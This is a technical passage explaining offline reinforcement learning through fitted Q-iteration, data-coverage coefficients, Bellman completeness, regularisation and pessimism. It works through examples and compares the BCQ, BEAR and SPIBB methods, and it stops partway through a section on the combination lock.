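# Pessimistic and regularised fitted Q-iteration for offline reinforcement learning with partial data coverage

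## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. A learner observes the state of a system, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward, and the system moves to a new state. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in Go and video games, came from learners that could repeatedly try actions and observe the results. In offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, with no new interaction.

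In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, Jiang and Xie (2025) name clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as settings that call for learning from a fixed dataset. These systems involve people, so nobody has an accurate simulator, and a learner that experimented freely would be experimenting on patients or students. Records of ordinary practice already exist, but they show only what followed from the actions somebody took. Fitted Q-iteration, which Damien Ernst and colleagues introduced in 2005, learns from such records by repeated regression, and its classical guarantees assume that the records have no important gaps.

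### States, values and backups

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule P that gives the probability of each next state s′, which depends only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, and the value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

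The Q-function of a policy, Qπ(s, a), is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The optimal policy has the highest Q-function, Q⋆, and it obeys the Bellman optimality equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the next state s′. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q⋆ in each state, is optimal.

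The equation can be solved iteratively by substituting a guess into the right-hand side and taking the result as the new guess. One such update of a state-action value is called a backup. For example, suppose action a in state s gives a reward of 1 and leads to state x with probability 0.8 and to state y with probability 0.2, with γ = 0.9. The current estimates for the two available actions are 5 and 3 in x, and 2 and 0 in y. The backup uses the larger estimate in each state and gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) = 4.96. Each round of backups over all state-action pairs multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to Q⋆ from any starting point.

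That convergence needs exact rewards and transition probabilities. With estimates, the maximum is the step most vulnerable to error. If the estimate of 5 should be 2, the correct backup is 3.52, so the update overestimates the value at state s by 1.44, and the next round carries that error further back. An underestimate can be harmless. If the action estimated at 3 is really worth 4.5, the backup is the same because the maximum is still 5.

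### What the data cover

An offline dataset is a list of n transitions (s, a, r, s′). The usual analysis assumes that each pair (s, a) is drawn independently from a data distribution μ, which the learner generally does not know, and that r and s′ then come from the true process. Independence is a simplification, because real logs are trajectories, in which neighbouring entries depend on each other.

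To compare a policy with the data, one needs to know where the policy goes. Its occupancy is how often it visits each state-action pair, discounted over time:

dπ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a under π)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the occupancies add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two distributions:

Cπ = max over (s, a) of dπ(s, a) / μ(s, a)

The literature also calls it concentrability. A pair that the policy visits and the data distribution leaves out makes it infinite. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, work out the case with a single state and a single step, where the coefficient of a policy that always takes action a is simply 1/μ(a). Take two actions, A and B, and a log in which A makes up 90% of the entries:

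| Policy | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A or B with equal chance | 0.56 | 5 | 5 |
| Same mixture as the log | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst ratio matters because a good regression fit keeps the squared error small only on average over μ. If that average is 0.01 and all of the error is on action B, which supplies a tenth of the data, the squared error there is 0.1, ten times the average. In general, the mean squared error under the distribution a policy induces is at most the policy's coverage coefficient times the mean squared error on the data.

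All-policy coverage means that the coefficient stays below some limit for every candidate policy. In the table the limit is 10, and the log could lower it only by trying B more often; an even split would bring it down to 2. The requirement becomes severe over many steps. A process that branches like a tree, with two actions at each of twenty steps, has 2²⁰ endpoints, a little over a million. However the data spread over the endpoints, at least one gets no more than a millionth of the probability, yet some policy reaches it with certainty. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used such trees to prove that, without restrictions on the dynamics, no method can guarantee learning from a reasonable number of samples, even with the most favourable data distribution. The coefficient can stay much smaller when a few hidden states determine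 the dynamics. For an environment whose high-dimensional images come from a few hidden grid positions, they showed that some data distribution keeps the coefficient no larger than the number of positions times the number of actions.

Single-policy coverage is a much weaker condition, because the coefficient must be small only for the comparator policy, the one against which the learned policy's value is measured. Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues explain the difference with medical records in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020). Doctors rarely choose a treatment that they expect to turn out badly, so for many conditions such treatments are rare in the records or absent. In an invented example, 10,000 patients have the same condition, and 9,000 got the standard treatment, 990 an alternative, and 10 a drug that most doctors think dangerous. Treated as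 a one-step problem, the coefficients for the three treatments are about 1.1, 10 and 1,000. All-policy coverage must include the 1,000, even though hardly anyone would want the learned policy to prescribe that drug. Single-policy coverage holds comfortably if the standard treatment is the best one, or if the comparator is another physician's good practice.

Analyses assume the stronger condition because a learner that trusts its estimates chooses whichever policy looks best, and nobody can know in advance which one that will be. The analysis has to control the error on both the optimal policy and the learned one, so it requires the data to cover every policy. Such a learner can also fail in practice without this condition. Rashidinejad and colleagues studied the simplest case, a learner that takes the action with the highest average reward in the log. For every dataset size from 500 upwards,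 they found a one-step problem in which the best action supplies more than 90% of the data and the learner still loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their illustration has a good action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and poor actions that give a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. One of the poor actions appears in the log once and happens to give 1, so the learner chooses it.

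The standard remedy is pessimism, which means using a low value estimate wherever the data are too thin to support a higher one. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtracted from each average a penalty that shrinks with the number of trials, and the loss on such problems fell roughly as one over the square root of the dataset size. With enough data, their learned policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, even if the data miss the best policy altogether. Liu and colleagues sought this kind of guarantee for fitted Q-iteration by setting to zero any next-step value whose state-action pair is too rare in the data.

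### What the function class must contain

A learner can store one value per state-action pair when there are only a few states. When states are images or patient histories, there are too many for this, so the learner searches a function class F, a set of candidate Q-functions such as all linear functions of some features or all functions a given neural network can represent. Realisability means that F contains the true value function the learner is trying to find, usually Q⋆. In ordinary regression, this assumption would be natural and sufficient.

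Fitted Q-iteration also requires Bellman completeness, which means that the Bellman backup of any function in F must be in F. Each round fits a function in F to the backup of the previous round's function, so if F contains nothing close to that backup, the fit will be poor however much data there is.

A process with two states and one action in each is enough to show this. State s₁ gives reward 0 and leads to s₂, which gives reward 1 and ends the process. The pair (u, v) denotes the function with value u at s₁ and v at s₂. With discount factor γ = 0.9, the true value function is (0.9, 1), and the backup of (u, v) is (0.9v, 1).

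The class containing only (0.9, 1) is realisable and complete, since that function is its own backup. Adding the function (0, 0) keeps the class realisable but makes it incomplete, because the backup of (0, 0) is (0, 1), which is not in the class. Suppose that 60% of the data come from s₁ and that the learner starts at (0, 0). The regression targets are then 0 at s₁ and 1 at s₂. Choosing (0, 0) again gives a mean squared error of 0.4 × 1² = 0.4, while choosing the true function gives 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486. The learner therefore keeps (0, 0) in every round, even with unlimited data from both states and the true function in the class. Adding (0, 1) to the class restores completeness, and the learner then goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (0.9, 1) in two rounds.

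Chen and Jiang pointed out that enlarging a function class can break completeness but never realisability, so the usual remedy for a poor fit, a richer class, may make matters worse. The fitted values can also grow without limit. Jiang and Xie describe a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which this happens even though the class is linear with a single parameter and contains the true function, the data are infinite, and every regression is exact.

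Realisability, completeness and single-policy coverage are not sufficient together. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, constructed a family of problems that satisfies all three, with only four functions in the class and a coverage coefficient of at most 2 for the optimal policy. The first action decides between two regions. In one, the well-recorded action is the right one. In the other, the rewarding action is one of two that never occur in the data, and the learner can only guess which. The value functions in the class are the same for the states just inside either region, so they do not help to tell the regions apart. The learner must either detect a small difference Δ in the first reward, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or search through the transitions, which takes on the order of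 the square root of the number of states. For any fixed amount of data, every method therefore fails on some problem in the family if Δ is small enough and there are enough states. A guarantee under partial coverage needs something more, such as a clear margin between the best action and the rest, a stronger condition on the function class, or a change to the objective.

### Three things that regularisation can restrain

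Many of those changes to the objective are called regularisation, which means adding a term that restrains something. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) groups earlier work by whether the penalty applies to the value function, a learned model of the environment, or the policy. Fitted Q-iteration learns no model, so only the value and policy categories apply here. The value category needs splitting, because limiting a value function's complexity is different from limiting how large its values can be.

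Regularisation was first used in fitted Q-iteration to limit the complexity of the fitted function. In *Regularized Fitted Q-iteration for Planning in Continuous-Space Markovian Decision Problems*, Farahmand, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2009) added to each regression a penalty on the function's roughness, multiplied by a coefficient λ. A larger λ in effect restricts the search to a smaller space of functions. Their error bound has one term that grows with λ and another that falls as λ and the number of samples grow, and the best λ balances the two. The penalty protects against overfitting but does not replace coverage, and they assumed that the data-collecting policy takes every action with positive probability in every state.

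A squared penalty that pulls value estimates towards zero is pessimistic only where zero is a low value. In a table of values, this penalty makes each action's estimate its total reward divided by (number of trials + λ). With λ = 1, the estimate for an action tried once with a reward of 1 drops from 1 to 0.5. It then falls below the estimate for a good action that averaged 0.6 over 90 trials, which barely changes. When rewards are negative, the same penalty can favour the less tested action. The estimate for an action tried once with a reward of −0.8 rises to −0.4, which beats that of an action that averaged −0.6 over 90 trials.

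Regularising the values themselves is a deliberate form of pessimism. The added term penalises high values on actions that the data do not support, and conservative Q-learning (2020) is the best-known example. A learner can also be pessimistic without an added term, by subtracting a penalty from each estimate or cutting off the backup from rare state-action pairs.

Regularising the policy leaves the value estimates alone and charges for the choice of action. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025), on problems in which the learner sees the state only partly, gives a common form, the Kullback–Leibler penalty:

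Ω(p) = (1/β) · Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a) / p_ref(a) )

Here p is the policy's distribution over actions in a state, p_ref is a reference distribution, and a smaller β means a heavier penalty. If the reference is the 90/10 log from the table above, the penalty is 0.105/β for always taking A and 2.30/β for always taking B. The numerators are the logarithms of the coverage coefficients, 1.11 and 10, so in a one-step problem the penalty directly measures poor coverage. If the reference is an even split instead, the penalty is 0.69/β for either choice, and it favours randomness regardless of the data.

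A policy penalty can also be used to favour smooth policies. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, use one for decisions that are whole curves or maps, such as the pattern of radiation intensity in a cancer treatment. In their worked example, every action that the permitted policies can select lies some distance from every action in the log. Their guarantee still holds because of a separate condition on how well the logged actions reveal differences between candidate value functions.

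## Fitted Q-iteration with no constraint

Fitted Q-iteration turns the backups of value iteration into a series of ordinary regression problems. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel named the method in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Ormoneit and Sen (2002) had run the same loop with one family of regression methods, and Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel generalised it so that a user can choose regression trees, nearest neighbours or a neural network.

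### The algorithm

The inputs are a list of n transitions (s, a, r, s′) and a regression method that searches a function class F.

1. Set f₀(s, a) = 0 for every state-action pair.
2. For each transition i, compute a target yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · max over a′ of fₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ, a′).
3. Choose the fₖ in F with the smallest mean squared difference between fₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) and yᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then output the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest f_K in each state.

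Since f₀ is zero, the first round predicts the immediate reward. The second predicts the best total reward over two steps, and each later round extends the horizon by one step. Only the targets change between rounds. Each round is a separate regression, so the user can also choose a simpler or more complex model each time.

Ernst and colleagues give a rule for choosing the number of rounds from a bound on the policy's loss. If every regression were exact, the greedy policy after N rounds would fall short of the optimal return by at most 2γᴺB/(1 − γ)², where B is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and B = 1, 73 rounds bring this bound below 0.1. One could instead stop when two successive Q-functions are nearly equal, but with some regression methods that never happens.

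The loop never checks whether the data contain the pair (s′, a′) whose value it uses in a target. The maximum in step 2 is over every action available in s′, including actions that the data don't contain for that state. For those actions, the value of f is an extrapolation.

### Why the targets come from the previous round

Skipping the rounds and looking for one function that satisfies the Bellman equation, by putting the same f on both sides of the squared error, fails when transitions are random. Jamieson explains why in *Fitted Q-Iteration*, a University of Washington lecture. The expected loss is the squared gap between f and its Bellman backup (the squared Bellman error) plus the variance of the target. That variance depends on f, so the minimisation favours functions that are flat across the possible next states.

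Suppose state s gives no reward and leads to x or y with equal probability. Both end the process, x with a reward of 1 and y with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.45 for s, 1 for x and 0 for y. If 60% of the data come from s and 20% from each of the others, the true function has a loss of 0.6 × 0.45² = 0.1215, all of it from the randomness of the transition. A false function that keeps 0.45 for s but assigns 0.5 to both x and y has no loss at s and a loss of 0.25 at each of the other two, for a total of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The false function therefore has a lower loss than the true one, even with unlimited data.

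Fitted Q-iteration avoids the problem because its targets depend only on the previous function. The variance becomes a constant that every candidate pays equally.

Another remedy, used in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2008), is to estimate the variance with a second regression and subtract it. This needs no rounds, but the optimisation is much harder because one minimisation is nested inside another. Chen and Jiang proved that if fitted Q-iteration converges to a function, that function also solves the nested problem. If the nested problem's optimum is above zero, fitted Q-iteration has no function to converge to and oscillates.

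### Deriving the error bound

The derivation needs some notation. J(π) is the value of policy π from the starting distribution. Tf is the backup of f, and Tπf is the same backup with the next action chosen by π instead of by the maximum. f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions π takes in s. Jiang and Xie state the generalised performance-difference lemma, which holds for any function f and any two policies π and π′:

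J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · { E over dπ′ of [f(s, π′) − f(s, π)] + E over dπ′ of [Tπf − f] + E over dπ of [f − Tπf] }

The proof uses a telescoping sum. Along any path, the discounted sum of f(sₜ) − γf(sₜ₊₁) equals the value of f at the start. Subtracting the discounted rewards leaves the discounted sum of the gaps between f and its one-step backup, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) turns an average over the occupancy into a discounted sum over time. Along the path of π, this gives the amount by which f overstates J(π), which is the last expectation. Along the path of π′, it gives the amount by which J(π′) exceeds f's estimate for π, which splits into the other two expectations. Adding the two amounts gives the lemma.

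Now let π′ be the optimal policy π⋆ and let π be π_f, the greedy policy for f. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest f, so f(s, π⋆) − f(s, π_f) is never positive and can be dropped. For the greedy policy Tπf also equals Tf, which leaves:

J(π⋆) − J(π_f) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · { E over dπ⋆ of [Tf − f] + E over dπ_f of [f − Tf] }

Overestimating values along the learned policy's path therefore loosens the bound, as does underestimating them along the optimal policy's path. Underestimates that lie only on the learned policy's path do not loosen it.

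Regression controls neither expectation directly. It keeps the mean squared error small under the data distribution μ. Call that error ε². By the coverage argument of the previous section, the average error under a policy's occupancy is at most √Cπ · ε, so the loss is at most

(√Cπ⋆ + √Cπ_f) · ε / (1 − γ).

The second coefficient is for the learned policy π_f, which depends on the data. The usual analysis therefore assumes all-policy coverage, meaning that this coefficient stays below some constant C for every policy that any function in F could produce.

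In fitted Q-iteration itself, fₖ is close to the backup of fₖ₋₁, not to its own backup. Errors from each round feed into the next, and this costs another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The greedy policy also changes from round to round, so the assumption must extend to policies that switch rules over time. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class with |F| functions, Jamieson gives the following bound on the loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

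2√C/(1 − γ)² · { √(20 V² ln(2|F|²K/δ)/n) + √(3 ε_F) } + 2γᴷV/(1 − γ)

Here V = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value. The quantity ε_F measures how far F is from Bellman completeness, and is defined as the largest mean squared distance from the backup of a function in F to the nearest function in F. The term with n shrinks with more data, and the last term shrinks with more rounds. The term with ε_F does not shrink with more data.

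With γ = 0.9, a complete class of a million functions, 100 rounds, δ = 0.05 and C = 10, the bound guarantees a loss near 1, out of a maximum of 10, only with about 29 billion transitions. With C = 1,000, it requires a hundred times as many. The constants are crude, so these figures are not predictions, but the sample size the bound requires grows in proportion to C, which can be very large.

Chen and Jiang credit the original coverage coefficient to Rémi Munos, in 2003. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) proved bounds that scale with a discounted average of such coefficients and with the mismatch between the function class and its backups. They assumed a simulator that could generate transitions on demand, which is an easier setting than a fixed log. In *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) extended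 the theory to continuous actions by replacing the greedy step with a search through a restricted set of policies. Their 2008 paper on policy iteration dropped the simulator and used a single trajectory of one fixed policy. Chen and Jiang's 2019 version applies to a simplified setting but improves the rate. When the function class is complete, the loss falls as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/4) in earlier analyses of closely related settings. Halving the loss therefore takes four times the data instead of sixteen.

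### Why the coefficient can grow exponentially

In the branching tree of the previous section, the coefficient grows with the number of paths, which is exponential in the horizon. Chen and Jiang prove that no method can learn such trees efficiently. In their tree, every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one leaf that does so with probability 1/2 + ε. Finding that leaf is the same problem as finding one slightly biased coin among |A|ᴴ coins, where |A| is the number of actions and H, the depth, is about 1/(1 − γ). This takes on the order of |A|ᴴ/ε² flips, even for a learner that can choose which coins to flip. With ten actions and γ = 0.9, there are ten billion leaves. The result holds even though the construction comes with realisable and complete function classes whose log-size is only proportional to H.

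The coverage coefficient becomes very large when different action sequences lead to different states and the paths never rejoin. A long horizon alone does not make it large. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state that always returns to itself, with two actions and logged data in which the action is chosen at random. The coefficient never exceeds 2 there, because every trajectory passes through the same state. Importance sampling, an older method that reweights whole trajectories, has weights of 2ᴴ over H steps in the same example, or 1,024 over ten steps.

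The choice of function class can also weaken the coverage requirement. Jiang and Xie replace the largest density ratio with the largest ratio, over functions in F, of the mean squared Bellman error under the policy to that under the data. If F is linear in some features, the data then need to span only the feature directions that the policy visits, so the coefficient can be finite even if the policy visits state-action pairs that never occur in the data. This helps when the features are well chosen, but for plain fitted Q-iteration the condition must still hold for the learned policy, and so for every policy the algorithm could return.

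### Divergence with infinite data

Even with good coverage, the values can grow without bound. A small process similar to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1996 counterexample shows how. State s₁ leads to s₂, s₂ leads back to itself, there is one action, and every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The function class has a single parameter w and assigns w to s₁ and 2w to s₂, so it contains the true function at w = 0.

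Let half of the data come from each state, with γ = 0.9. If the current parameter is w, the targets are 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w in both states. The least-squares fit to those targets is

w′ = (1 × 1.8w + 2 × 1.8w) / (1² + 2²) = 1.08w.

The parameter grows by 8% a round, and after 100 rounds it is about 2,200 times its starting value. A run that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but any small error grows at the same rate. This happens even though the data are infinite, the regressions are exact, and the coverage coefficient is only 1.8 for a policy that starts in s₁. The cause is that completeness fails. The backup of (w, 2w) is (1.8w, 1.8w), which is not in the class unless w = 0, and the regression's best fit to it within the class has parameter 1.08w.

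Whether the values diverge depends on the data distribution. If a tenth of the data comes from s₁, matching the share of time the policy spends there, the multiplier drops to about 0.92 and the estimates shrink to the true values. At γ = 0.9, they diverge once more than a third of the data comes from s₁. Capping the values at V = 10 stops the growth, but the fit then stays at the cap, with values of 5 and 10 where both should be 0.

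Ernst and colleagues prove that fitted Q-iteration converges if the regression method predicts a weighted average of the training targets and the weights stay the same from round to round. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two sets of targets, so each round still shrinks differences by the factor γ. Nearest neighbours, fixed partitions of the state space, and trees with random splits that stay the same throughout all qualify. Ernst and colleagues nevertheless got consistently better results from trees whose splits depend on the targets, which lack this guarantee. The sequence can also converge to a poor function.

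### Penalising complexity

The complexity penalty from the previous section changes only step 3, the regression. In each round Farahmand, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2008), in *Regularized Fitted Q-iteration*, minimise this sum:

mean squared error to the targets + λ · ‖f‖²

The norm ‖f‖ comes from a kernel, a measure of similarity between state-action pairs. With the kernel used here, functions that oscillate quickly have a large norm. The minimiser is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, so each round amounts to solving one system of linear equations.

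The penalty controls the error of each regression on the data distribution. With the best λ, the mean squared error falls as M^(−1/(1 + d/s)), where M is the number of samples per round, d the dimension of the state and s a measure of the kernel's smoothness. If s is twice d, using 1,000 times as many samples cuts the error by a factor of 100.

They illustrated the trade-off on a line from −5 to 5, where an agent moves left or right in noisy steps of 0.2 and receives a reward that follows a sine wave. With 200 samples, the learned function fitted the noise at λ = 10⁻⁶, flattened the true shape at λ = 0.5, and was acceptable at λ = 0.01. In larger runs, rewards that oscillated faster gave larger errors, and the best λ depended on the frequency.

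None of this removes the coverage requirement. Their bound contains a coefficient c(m), the largest density ratio that any sequence of m policies can produce after m steps, and it averages these coefficients with weights that shrink as γᵐ. The average is less demanding than a single worst-case ratio because it stays finite as long as c(m) grows more slowly than exponentially. But each c(m) is still a supremum over all policies. In an infinite tree with two actions, c(m) is at least 2ᵐ, so with γ = 0.9 the terms grow at least as fast as 1.8ᵐ and the sum is infinite.

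The assumption was easy for Farahmand and colleagues to satisfy because they were planning with a simulator and could sample the states uniformly, which is impossible with a fixed log. Smoothness can help if the rare actions resemble well-recorded ones, but a smooth function can still be too high in a region with little data.

### The 101-arm example

A one-step problem isolates the failure from everything else. There is a single state with 101 actions, and the log has 1,000 entries. One action pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and it appears 900 times. The other 100 actions pay 0 or 1 with equal chance, and each appears once. (These counts are the expected ones; in a random log some of the rare actions would be missing and others would appear twice.)

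Fitted Q-iteration with a table of values needs only one round here, and its estimate for each action is the average reward in the log. For the good action, this is very close to 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.015. For a rare action, it is the reward from its single trial. About 50 of the 100 rare actions will have an estimate of 1, and the chance that none will is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The greedy policy picks an action with an estimate of 1, whose true mean is 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.2 lower than the good action's. Liu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the maximum, which can pick state-action pairs with few samples but high rewards.

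The performance-difference lemma gives this loss exactly. The learned policy's action has an estimated value of 1 and a true value of 0.5, an overestimate of 0.5 on the learned policy's path. The good action's estimate of 0.7 has essentially no error. The lemma subtracts the difference between the two estimates, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, from the overestimate, which leaves a loss of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

The regression error looks small. The squared error is 0.25 on each rare action, but these actions together make up a tenth of the data, so the mean squared error is only 0.025. The possible error on a single action is the root-mean-square error, 0.16, times the square root of that action's coverage coefficient. The coefficient is 1/0.9, about 1.1, for the good action, which gives a possible error of 0.17. It is 1/0.001 = 1,000 for a rare action, which gives 5, too large to be informative about a reward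 between 0 and 1.

More data would eventually correct the greedy choice. By a standard concentration inequality, about 95 trials of each rare action make it 95% likely that none of their averages reaches 0.7. At the same proportions, the log would need 95,000 entries, and 85,500 of them would be trials of an action that 900 trials had already measured well.

With λ = 1, the squared penalty from the previous section would also give the good action the highest estimate here, but only because 0 is the lowest reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward would make the lucky rare actions' estimates exactly 0, which is above the good action's negative estimate for any λ.

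If this choice comes at the end of a longer process, the backup passes the error to the preceding state. With γ = 0.9, that state's value is 0.27 too high, even if the log contains thousands of visits to it.

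## Limiting backups by action probability: BCQ, BEAR and SPIBB

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups proposed ways to keep actions with little data out of the backup. Each method restricts the backup using the data policy β, which chose the logged actions and takes action a in state s with probability β(a|s). These methods are now mostly of historical interest, but their failures explain why later work considered states and actions together.

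### Extrapolation error

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name "extrapolation error" to the error that enters a value estimate when a backup uses a next action that the data rarely or never show in that state. It has several sources. The state-action pair may be missing from the log, so its value is a guess based on nearby data. The transition frequencies in the log may differ from the true probabilities. The learned policy may also visit state-action pairs for which the regression had few data to fit.

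Fujimoto and colleagues analysed tabular Q-learning, which makes the same backups as fitted Q-iteration but one transition at a time. On a fixed log, it converges to the optimal values of a substitute for the real decision process. The transition probabilities in this substitute are the frequencies in the log, and any state-action pair missing from the log ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the table starts at 5, the value of every missing pair stays at 5.

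Their experiments used DDPG, a deep learning algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions, on a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two DDPG learners trained on identical data for a million steps, but only one chose the actions that generated the data. The offline learner did much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the offline learner soon moved to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. A learner that can act would try such an action, receive less reward than it predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot.

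More data of the same kind does not close the gap between estimated and actual returns. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained an unconstrained learner on expert data for a simulated running robot. Its value estimates were large and positive while its actual returns stayed negative, even with larger datasets.

### The three backup rules

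Fujimoto and colleagues called their method batch-constrained deep Q-learning, or BCQ. In its tabular form, the target for a transition (s, a, r, s′) is

y = r + γ · max over a′ with (s′, a′) in the data of f(s′, a′).

Tabular BCQ allows an action a′ in the target if it was recorded in s′ at least once. Continuous actions can't be tabulated this way, so the deep version trains a generative model on the log. The model generates n actions similar to those recorded near s′, and another network adjusts each by at most Φ. The target uses the adjusted action with the highest estimated value, where each value combines two networks' estimates and gives more weight to the lower one. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the method imitates the data, and with a large n and Φ it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Liu and colleagues brought the tabular rule closer to the deep one by requiring the estimated probability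 of a′ in s′ to exceed a threshold.

Kumar and colleagues thought that BCQ kept the learned policy too close to the data policy. If the data policy is nearly uniform, any policy close to it is nearly random, even when the log contains enough to learn something much better. Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), restricts which actions a policy may take and leaves their probabilities free. Let Π_ε be the set of policies that never take an action with β(a|s) < ε. The target is

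y = r + γ · max over π in Π_ε of E[ f(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π.

The best policy in this set puts all its weight on the best permitted action. In the tabular case, BEAR is therefore essentially BCQ with a non-zero threshold, as Liu and colleagues point out. The deep version cannot compute Π_ε, so it samples actions from the policy and from the data, and keeps a kernel-based distance between the two sets of actions below 0.05. With only four or five samples, this distance mostly reflects whether the two sets cover the same region.

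SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, uses counts. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, treat a pair as under-sampled if it occurs fewer than N times in the log. For under-sampled actions, the learned policy copies the data policy's probabilities. All the remaining probability goes to the best well-sampled action:

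y = r + γ · { Σ over under-sampled a′ of β(a′|s′) · f(s′, a′) + (1 − Σ over under-sampled a′ of β(a′|s′)) · max over well-sampled a′ of f(s′, a′) }

These rules give different results in the 101-arm example. Each rare action occurs once, so the original BCQ rule permits all of them and loses 0.2, as fitted Q-iteration does. A threshold of 0.01 on action probability excludes the rare actions, which each have probability 0.001, so the learner picks the good action. SPIBB with N = 10 keeps the data policy's combined 10% on the rare actions and puts 90% on the good one. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, a loss of 0.02.

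Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take an under-sampled action less often than the data policy does, but never more often. It drops the rare actions that gave a reward of 0 and keeps the 50 or so that gave 1, so its expected reward is 0.69. This variant has no safety proof, but in their experiments it was usually safer and performed better than the version that has one.

### What the proofs cover

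The main result for BCQ assumes a finite process with deterministic transitions and a log in which every recorded next state is also the starting point of a recorded transition, unless it ends the episode. Under these conditions, tabular BCQ converges to the best policy that uses only state-action pairs in the log. That policy does at least as well as the data policy from any state in the log. Determinism is essential because it lets one observation of a state-action pair reveal everything about that pair. One observation is not enough for the lucky arms in the 101-arm example.

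Kumar and colleagues allow for random transitions and for errors in each backup. Their bound on the eventual loss, for a set of policies Π, is

γ/(1 − γ)² · { C(Π) · error on the data + ((1 − γ)/γ) · α(Π) }.

Here C(Π) is a discounted coverage coefficient for the policies in Π alone, and α(Π) measures how much the restriction costs when the optimal policy lies outside the set. Raising ε shrinks the set, which lowers the first quantity and raises the second. They then bound C(Π_ε) by the data policy's own coefficient times

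1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) · f(ε)),

where f(ε) is the smallest share of the data in any state that the permitted policies can reach. The user chooses ε, but the environment determines f(ε). With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and a rarest state that holds 1/1,024 of the data, the factor is about 4,600. Liu and colleagues note that these theorems also rely on a finite state space.

SPIBB's guarantee is for finite problems as well, and it compares the learned policy with the data policy instead of the optimal one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the data policy by at most

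(4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ),

minus the gain that it shows in a model built from the log. V is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Take 25 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05. At N = 10, the first term is about 181, on a problem where no return exceeds 1. It falls to 0.1 only when N is about 33 million.

The threshold used in practice is far from that. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which introduced a successor method, uses N = 10 in its experiments. The case for SPIBB at such thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment on small finite problems 100,000 times, and SPIBB beat the existing methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

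### The combination lock

BCQ and BEAR judge an action by its share of the choices made in a state, regardless of how many observations that share is based on. Suppose the log contains 100,000 visits to one state and the data policy took some action there 1,000 times. The action's share is 1%, so a 5% threshold excludes it. But an action taken once in a state with two visits has a share of 50% and passes. Kumar and colleagues conceded that limits on actions can be too strict, especially when the data come from a mixture of policies. Liu and colleagues worried that the limits can be too permissive.

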